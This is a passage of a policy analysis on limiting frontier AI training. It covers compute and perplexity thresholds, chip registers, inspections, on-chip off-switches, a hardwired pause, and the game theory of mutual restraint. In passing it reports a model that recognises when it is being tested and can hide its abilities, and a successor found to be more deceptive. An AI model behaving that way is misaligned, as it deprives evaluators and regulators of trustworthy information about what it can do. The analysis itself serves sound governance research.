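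Cohere's comparisons of language models are less convincing because they compare size instead of compute. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, a fivefold difference. The example still supports Cohere's point, but much less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

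Cohere also objected that existing models probably did not reach the thresholds, so the laws would overlook present dangers. Existing models had not reached the American threshold at the time, but GPT-4 had probably passed the European one of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used twice that amount in 2023.

Post-training has since become a much bigger problem for the thresholds. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute, noting that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A regulator who counted only pretraining would miss these large gains because they took little compute.

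Training compute can be a very inaccurate measure of what a model can do. GPT-5 probably took less of it than GPT-4.5, a weaker model. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put GPT-5 below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the American laws, and Grok 4, which performed about as well, far above it. If those estimates are right, a rule that applied the threshold to each model separately would have covered Grok 4 and missed GPT-5.

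OpenAI's records of its pretraining fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's base models improved very little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was better because it was larger. He concludes that almost all the other progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

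Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's latest models are far ahead of GPT-5.2 in pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had argued that nearly every major AI regulation relied on the belief that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities, and that recent events undermined this belief. Its argument fairly described the previous two years at OpenAI but has proved a poor forecast. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, so measuring compute would capture only part of it.

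### Capability that comes from inference

A developer can also get more from a finished model by giving it more computation when it answers, a stage called inference. The model can reason for longer, or try many times and keep the best attempt. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU Act and the revoked executive order impose no duties on inference. In his example, an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model did enough extra work on each answer.

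Developers would have to pay for that work every time. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. If the extra reasoning takes 100 times as much, each answer costs about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more, and the saving on training would cover

(10²⁶ − 10²⁴) ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 5 billion answers.

A service with 100 million users who each ask five questions a day would give five billion answers in ten days, which would use up the saving from a smaller training run. So a company that sells to the public may still prefer the larger run. But a company that uses a model only for its own research, or a group of hackers, may never need that many answers. A threshold on training compute is therefore most likely to miss a model that a few users give difficult tasks, which could be very dangerous.

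A model's danger also depends on the tools and software around it. The number of agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not affect the compute used to train their model. Ansari adds that developers can compress abilities into small models that run on ordinary computers, where no cloud company could monitor them.

Ansari says these trends have made the proposition "training compute determines capability" false at the frontier, but still accepts compute thresholds as a preliminary filter, as Heim and Koessler do. Heim and Koessler claimed only that training compute and capability are correlated, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a government needs besides thresholds. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference. A company can count reinforcement learning compute before it releases a model, but it cannot know by then how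 much inference its customers will use or what software they will build.

### How quickly better methods erode a threshold

Algorithmic efficiency causes slower but more predictable trouble. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, then after n years it is

C₀ ÷ aⁿ

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. Researchers disagree widely about a. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* cites a range from Epoch AI of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If those are also doubling times, a is between 1.8 and 6.3. Three times a year, the figure that Scher and colleagues use, is in the middle. The highest estimates run from 16 to 60.

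The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model four years after it took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The cost estimates are based on H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, with no fall in the price of computing.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after four years (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | $14 million |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²³ | $170,000 |
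| 6 times | 7.7 × 10²¹ | $11,000 |
| 16 times | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | $210 |
| 60 times | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | $1 |

The last two rows are not believable as forecasts, because they imply that within four years a developer could match a leading model with a training run that costs a few dollars. Rates that high may hold for one year but not for four. They may describe how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already demonstrated, partly by training on the stronger model's answers.

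Even at a rate of three, a small business could produce in the fifth year a dangerous ability that only the richest companies could produce in the first. At a rate of six, a keen amateur could afford to. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and that a developer who benefits is not evading the rule. A regulator would therefore have time to respond, if the law let it change the threshold quickly.

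A regulator would also have to know whether to raise or lower the threshold. The European Commission says it chose 10²⁵ FLOP to capture the most advanced models, but the largest known training runs are now far above that. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU threshold stays fixed while the largest runs keep growing, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP. If the threshold isn't raised, the law will cover more and more ordinary models.

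Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year and training efficiency triples each year. Over four years, a government would have to raise a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to about 6 × 10²⁷ to keep covering only the largest runs, but lower it to about 1.2 × 10²³ to keep covering the same capability. The two figures differ by a factor of about 50,000.

A higher threshold suits a regulator who wants to find new dangers when they first appear, since they will probably appear in the largest models, while a lower one is better for keeping a known danger away from careless people. The regulator can let the threshold rise if society has learned to defend itself against an ability by the time many people can afford to train models that have it. Otherwise, raising the threshold would exempt dangerous models from supervision just as more people became able to build them.

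### Testing capability, or counting money

The obvious alternative is to measure what a model can do. A good capability test would have given GPT-5 and Grok 4 similar scores regardless of how their developers trained them. It would also reflect the effects of tools and extra inference, if the testers used them.

Tests of a model's abilities can begin only once there is a model to test, which is too late to avoid the risks of training it. They also measure only the abilities that testers thought to look for. A model that recognises when it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often does, can hide what it can do.

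Capability thresholds can also be vague. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticises one of OpenAI's thresholds for referring to a "generational improvement" without defining it. OpenAI would act when AI made progress five times as fast, while Anthropic's threshold was twice as fast. If a law set the limit at two, METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic could not show whether the company had crossed it, because the margin of error extends well above two.

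Revenue and spending are easier to measure than compute. California's $500 million revenue test separates established companies from small ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending test would cover companies whose models used too little compute to meet the usual thresholds. But both are worse measures of danger than compute. A laboratory can raise billions from investors before it has any revenue, and a company can earn a lot by selling a harmless product to many people. Transformer adds that a regulator can count a model's users only after its release, which may be too late.

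A revenue test works best alongside a compute threshold, to decide which companies can afford to comply. It would be dangerous as the only condition, because the models of most concern for alignment may be ones a company has not yet released.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed comparing models by how well they predict data, a measure that falls between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on the grounds that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step towards the shared limits the company wants.

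OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that the scaling laws describe:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 per cent.

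| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 per cent | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40 per cent | Useful chains of thought (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47 per cent | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 per cent | Further new abilities expected, of unknown kinds |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do. A model's prediction score also reflects better pretraining algorithms, which a count of FLOP doesn't capture, so a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks it is much better than compute alone for pacing AI development. Developers can also watch the score during pretraining, so they could stop a run when the score reached an agreed limit.

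Pachocki admits that perplexity has four weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes. Companies use different training data and tests, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not account for chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models much more capable without lowering the base model's perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

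Because the minimum is unknown, it is hard to decide how far apart to set the limits. The steps from 0.99 to 0.91 and from 0.76 to 0.68 are the same size, but if the lowest possible score were 0.6, the first would cut the avoidable error by 21 per cent, from 0.39 to 0.31, and the second would cut it by half, from 0.16 to 0.08. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Equally spaced limits would therefore become more permissive as the models became more dangerous.

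Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI measures the score on a fixed sample of its own code, which its models had not seen in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Other companies cannot use that sample unless OpenAI shares it, and if it did, they could train on it. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. An outside evaluator could solve much of the problem by testing every company's models on a secret set of new texts, though the scores would still need adjusting for models that divide text into different tokens.

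The third weakness has had a direct test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 openly released reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He used each base model's perplexity and the finished model's release date to predict its score on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Among models with equal perplexity, the score still rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so

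6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52 per cent

of the progress would have continued at a fixed perplexity. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 to 75 per cent. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages instead of code, which partly answers a complaint that OpenAI's sample flatters models trained heavily on code.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, though he is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. Companies would also shift effort to post-training and inference under a limit, so progress might slow by less than half. They might even worsen their models' perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may be as capable as any other.

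Halving the speed would still help alignment researchers, and OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations. But perplexity is no better than compute at predicting which dangers will appear. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would emerge at each score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Perplexity also doesn't measure alignment. OpenAI learned by testing GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and neither its perplexity nor its training compute would have shown this.

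### The cost of errors under each kind of rule

In a hypothetical case, 60 planned training runs exceed a certain amount of compute, and three would produce dangerous models. A smaller run with better methods would produce a fourth. If that amount is a reporting threshold, 57 harmless projects go through some unnecessary paperwork and tests, and the government doesn't hear about one dangerous model. If it is a ceiling, the government forbids 57 harmless projects, and a company can legally train the fourth dangerous model.

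Compute is a good enough measure of danger for setting a reporting threshold. Reporting a harmless model costs little compared with a frontier training run. Other rules, such as the Commission's power to designate a smaller model or duties that apply to a whole company, can cover some dangerous models below the threshold. Developers also have little reason to redesign a model to avoid a report. The law should count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which is no longer a negligible part of training, and the regulator should review the threshold every year. Raising it as the largest runs grow makes sense only if officials have another way to monitor abilities that are becoming cheaper to develop.

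A ceiling on training runs needs a better measure of danger than compute, because blocking safe runs and allowing dangerous ones are both harmful. If companies could not train larger models, they would put more money and people into better algorithms, post-training and inference, which would make compute a worse measure of danger. These methods may therefore improve faster under a ceiling than they have in the past. Some improvements depend on large-scale experiments that a ceiling would prevent, so the effect could be smaller.

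Supporters of a ceiling deal with the imprecision by setting the limit well below the suspected danger. If the margin is a factor of M, better methods use it up in

log M ÷ log a years.

A thousandfold margin lasts a little over six years if efficiency triples annually, but only 3.9 years if it rises sixfold. If extra inference can also replace 99 per cent of the training, as in Ansari's illustration, the margin starts at only tenfold and lasts 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would shorten all these periods.

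A fixed ceiling on compute could hold back dangerous capabilities for a few years, but not for the decades that some of its supporters have in mind. To make it last longer, a government would have to lower it repeatedly or combine it with the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose. Compute is still the natural basis for a decision before training starts, because the alternatives give officials less information at that stage. A government could add a limit on perplexity during the run to account for some of the gains from better algorithms, but it would still have to test the finished model for capabilities added by post-training and inference.

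## Whether limits on training can be verified and enforced

A government that prohibits or licenses large training runs has to find out who is doing them and be able to stop them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares enforcement to employers withholding tax from wages before anyone can avoid it, and verification to auditors checking the accounts afterwards. If companies could secretly break a limit on training, careful companies would fall behind careless ones, and alignment researchers would not get the time the limit was meant to give them.

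### Why governments could control chips

Algorithms are easy to copy, but frontier training also takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in an interview with Nautilus that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone secretly breaking a limit on training would have to use a similar number of chips for a similar time while pretending to use them for other work.

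A few companies control the main steps in making AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and Zeiss in Germany is the only supplier of their mirrors. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, or halt production if tracking failed.

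Packaging and memory may be the best places to apply controls. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). Inspectors would therefore see mostly AI chips at an advanced packaging plant, but mostly chips for phones and other products at an advanced logic factory. Halting all advanced logic production would also be far more expensive. Chips made with TSMC's 7-nanometre and finer processes brought in 74 per cent of its wafer revenue in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

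### Five ways to check

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close each was to use in April 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well such methods work as sites get smaller. The table draws on both.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in 2026 | What it reveals about lawful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Missing or diverted chips | Needs engineering but no new research | Who owns the chips and where they are |
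| Reports from cloud providers | Large rented clusters and probable training | Providers already have the records | Who rents computing power, and how much |
| Inspection of data centres | Undeclared chips and forbidden work at known sites | Ready, but needs many people | Possibly code, data and model weights |
| Mechanisms in the chips | Runs above a limit, which some designs could also stop | Needs research, then years to spread | Little, if the design works |
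| Intelligence | Undeclared sites | Ready for large sites | Little from satellites, but a lot from interviews and intercepted messages |

A register would give each chip an identifier and record where it went, from the factory until its destruction. Officials could check a chip's location by having a nearby server send it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so

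distance ≤ (speed of light × time) ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server within four milliseconds is no more than 600 kilometres from it. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Registering chips that companies have already bought would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Owners in China have about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown buyers have 3.4 million. After further tracing, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Fithian expects tax records to help, because a business that buys $10 million worth of computers normally declares them to reduce its tax bill.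 But smuggled chips may leave no records, as Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI points out in *The Closing Window*. Poor information has already caused trouble for American export controls on chips, which CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) called hard to target well.

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari cites software that used such records to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged could be honest if violations are rare. If customers described 10,000 large jobs as inference and ten were really training, the software would flag nine or ten of those ten and about 500 honest jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works on customers who disguise their training. Cloud companies also have no records of training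 that developers run in their own data centres.

Inspectors can go to those data centres, compare the chips with the register, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. Assigning ten inspectors to each site would take up to about 13,000 people, based on a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts. There are probably more such sites now.

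To check a run that a developer has declared, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, with a record of the data used in between. The inspectors would rerun a random sample of the intervals and see whether they got the same weights. If the developer had falsified a fraction f of the intervals, checking k of them would expose it with probability

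1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the developer falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified interval. The checks would not reveal a run that the developer had kept secret, and Ansari says that researchers have not yet made the method provably secure.

Rerunning the work would also give inspectors access to a company's most valuable secrets. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, describes the same problem with safety evaluations, where a developer may have to give an outside auditor the model itself. It proposes building checks into the chips so that a company could prove particular facts without revealing other information.

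### Chips that enforce the rules

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed chips that could limit the total FLOP in a training run, or prove, without revealing the training data, that a developer had not used certain data. In this design, a second processor in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that passes in and out of the AI chip.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading control of each chip across thousands of tiny security circuits built into it. Each circuit would have a usage allowance that ran down as the chip worked, and only a new licence from the authorities would renew it. The chip would generate a new random number for each licence, so its owner could not reuse an old licence. Without licences, the circuits would disrupt essential parts of the chip until it stopped working.

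Ansari estimates that each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate is tight because protection against physical attacks would take up more space.

As of April 2026, nobody had made a chip with either design, let alone tested one against attackers. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. If chip companies started in January 2027, the new chips would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. A government that wanted a limit before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors or switch chips off.

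The chips would not need to withstand every attack. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably disable the controls on a few chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a back door inserted at the factory, which would affect an entire production run. He would accept chips on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

A chip that reports only whether its owner has obeyed the limit reveals much less than an inspector would learn. But whoever issues the licences could shut down a hospital's or a foreign government's computers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Some researchers have suggested requiring several governments to approve each licence or shutdown jointly. That would make abuse harder, though nobody has worked out in detail what happens if one government refuses to answer.

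### How small a secret site could be

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs rows of cooling towers, which stand out beside a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. This estimate comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

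The importance of this limit depends on how much training a government is trying to prevent. The table shows how long a secret site would need for training runs of different sizes, assuming its H100 chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
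| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |

Satellites can detect violations of a 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling, since anyone who wanted to exceed it within a year would need a site far larger than the smallest they can detect. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month, and a site that size is too small for satellites to detect.

The lower ceiling may still be safer. Fithian says that any discussion of verification should start with the scale of violation worth worrying about. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling far below the level at which they expect danger, so a cheat who slightly exceeded it would break the agreement without creating a dangerous model. If danger started at 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheat would need a run of that size under either ceiling. *AI breakout time* adds that a higher limit gives governments less time to react,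 partly because the models developers could legally train would help a cheat build the next ones.

This protection weakens as better methods reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Spreading training over many small sites could also weaken enforcement. Satellites are less useful when somebody is actively hiding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Whistleblowers might reveal some of these sites, though a smaller site has fewer employees who could report it.

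### Enforcement at home and verification abroad

A government can demand records from companies in its own country, question their staff under oath, and prosecute anyone who lies. The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic took Claude Fable 5, a finished model, offline within a day, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Stopping secret training would be harder, but only a few American companies can afford frontier runs.

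A simple rule would also be easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on inference for customers. Inspectors would not have to decide which experiments counted as capability research, because all experiments would be banned. The rule would also stop alignment experiments that need training or internal inference, so it would suit an emergency better than a long pause.

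Ansari considers current methods sufficient for national reporting and licensing laws. But the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them. This gap results from governments' choices, and they could fill much of it with inspectors and access to company records.

Rival countries can't rely on each other's courts. If the United States and China agreed to a limit, each would have to convince the other that it had no hidden project, while protecting its commercial and military secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent violations at known sites, but their study doesn't cover how the two countries would check each other's inspections. According to Ansari, many of the methods best suited to a treaty, such as chips that meter their own use, are also the furthest from ready. Fist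 and colleagues therefore want the American government to speed up work on verification between parties that distrust each other.

Military sites are the hardest case. A government may refuse to let foreigners into a secret data centre or research programme even if nothing forbidden is happening there, so its rival could not tell from a refusal whether it was breaking the rules. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging, but inspectors can detect radiation from nuclear material, while AI chips look much like other electronic parts and model weights are easy to copy.

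Countries could partly check a military site from outside, using satellite images, power connections and records of chip sales. A secret project would also need some of the few researchers who can advance the frontier, and rivals might notice if several of them disappeared from public work. That clue would be much less useful once AI systems could do most of the research.

If neither side trusted any way of monitoring how the other used its chips, both could power down their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off. The inspectors would need no new technology and no access to code or data. But the chips could no longer serve customers either, so businesses and governments that depended on AI would have a strong reason to oppose the agreement. The inspections would also cover only the chips that inspectors knew about.

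An American limit therefore looks enforceable with existing methods, at least for the largest runs. A limit binding both the United States and China is also technically possible, but in the next few years it would require inspectors in each other's data centres, and some doubt about smaller or military sites would remain.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on how to pause frontier training for about ten years. Under the plan, factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, call this a hardwired pause and summarise it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion piece that Mint also published in English.

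The new chips would restrict a user's ability to perform operations that training involves but inference does not need. Engineers could also make a chip that runs only approved models. In the strictest design, they would build a single model's structure and weights permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want one while a better model comes out every few months. A pause in training new models would make these chips more attractive because the approved models would stay current for longer.

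Governments would phase out the existing chips as factories made enough new ones to replace them. In the meantime, they would have to find and register the vast majority of the old chips and verify that nobody was using them for frontier training. Because new hardware takes years to design and spread, the plan would at first depend on the same registers and inspections as an ordinary ceiling.

Researchers could still use some training chips for declared work under international supervision, in what the authors call scientific preserves. Alignment research would probably need these preserves, since many possible remedies for deception involve training a model differently. The authors suggest them only as a possibility, so it is unclear how much research the preserves could support.

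The authors think a decade is feasible because cheating would require so much hardware. To go significantly beyond Astra, a cheater would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while convincing everyone that the chips were doing something else. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The authors also expect both countries to weigh the immediate gain from cheating against what they would lose if the agreement collapsed and the race resumed.

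They say the length of the pause depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. For example, a run might need 100,000 chips today, with the number needed for the same result in the same time falling at a steady rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 59,000 | 27,000 | 7,300 |
| 2 times | 25,000 | 3,100 | 98 |
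| 3 times | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |

If progress cuts the computing power needed for the run threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the run would fit in a site near the limit of satellite detection after two years and in an ordinary office after ten. Governments could not find every pair of chips, so a ten-year pause would work only if progress were much slower.

Progress would probably be slower because researchers could not test new methods in large runs. But the plan leaves companies plenty of chips for inference, and Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could find better algorithms through inference alone. The list of approved models would have to exclude any that were good at this. Otherwise, AI systems could work out during the pause how to train a successor on much less hardware.

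The plan would also limit the jump that could follow a pause, because companies could not use inference-only chips for training. If the pause failed after eight years, they would first have to restart production of chips that can train models.

The authors acknowledge that the plan could fail if the count of existing chips were incomplete or if leaders in the United States or China lost patience. Governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and the tools for checking existing chips need more work. Because nobody could train a competitor, the developers of the approved models might also become monopolists, and governments would have to regulate how they used that power. The ten-year version assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused.

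### How governments could lose the option

A government may think a limit is unnecessary now but still want to be able to impose one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that would make this harder. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The reversible ones include lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to allow inspections. The spread of untracked chips would be difficult to reverse, and governments could cause it themselves by stockpiling chips in expectation of a ban.

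The most serious of the nearly irreversible developments is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also uses this term for models that could help build one. Training a frontier model may take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because training normally leaves copies on many machines. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters everywhere.

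Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He recommends five things:

- tracking existing AI chips, and requiring new ones to confirm their location in order to work
- keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment
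- developing ways to distinguish training from inference that can resist attacks by states
- making companies report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware
- starting talks with China, for example by exchanging the locations of major data centres.

None of these would stop a training run. Barnett says they would cost relatively little now, and that governments would need much the same equipment and information whether they wanted to slow, steer or halt AI development. Amodei's plan would also benefit from them, because an official who can block a training run still has to know whether the company has obeyed.

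His argument is strongest for cheap measures that governments could later undo, such as reporting and research on monitoring. It is weaker for his suggestion that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to track but also make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few large companies, some of which develop frontier models. Since nobody can identify the point of no return, a government could also use his reasoning to justify almost any restriction at any time.

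Ansari estimates that a few countries will control advanced chip production until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or about 2036 on optimistic ones. Chips with built-in controls may not be widespread until 2035, so even a short delay in developing them could make them too late. China is already trying to build its own version of every part of the supply chain. Fithian says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad.

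Export controls meant to slow this effort can also encourage it. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls lead the rival country to innovate faster, while lax ones let it keep evading them. If the United States uses its control over chips mainly to hold China back, it may therefore lose that control sooner, along with one of the best ways to enforce a limit both countries had accepted.

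## Whether rival companies and states would accept limits

A government can use inspections to check whether a rival is obeying a limit on training, but both sides must first be willing to accept the limit. Companies and governments may each prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to go first.

### When each side gains by continuing

In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop training larger models. They could be companies or countries. Each cell of the table shows the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The numbers are made up.

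| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping too and 4 by continuing, because continuing lets it win B's customers or gain a military advantage. If B continues, A gets nothing by stopping and 1 by continuing. A therefore continues regardless of what it expects B to do. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

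Fear of a shared catastrophe changes the developers' choice. Suppose both see a 10 per cent chance that further training, by either or both, would lead to a disaster in which each loses 20. Each developer's expected loss is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 unless both stop.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by stopping if B stops (3 instead of 2), but still does better by continuing if B continues (−1 instead of −2). The right choice depends on how far A trusts B. If A thinks B will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) and continuing is worth 2q − (1 − q), so A should stop if q is more than one half.

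Both developers have to believe in the danger. If B puts the chance of disaster below 5 per cent, its expected loss is less than 1, so it gains by continuing when A stops. A knows this, so it continues too. A would stop alone only if it thought its own training added more than 5 percentage points to the risk.

Verification can help even if neither developer fears a disaster. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability v, and the other developer then resumes training soon enough to deny the cheat a lead. With the payoffs in the first table, cheating is worth

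4(1 − v) + 1v = 4 − 3v

which is less than 3 if v is more than one third. But if winning the race were worth 10 instead of 4, v would have to be more than 78 per cent. Leaders who believe that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance will therefore want much better inspections before they agree to a limit.

### How companies plan for competitors

Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. She expects this disadvantage to grow as AI takes over research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A rival with fully automated research might do several months' worth of work during a one-month pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken competitors into account in their safety policies.

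Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptable, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise applied whatever other companies did. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, the company dropped it. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its new commitments depend on its competitors:

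| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
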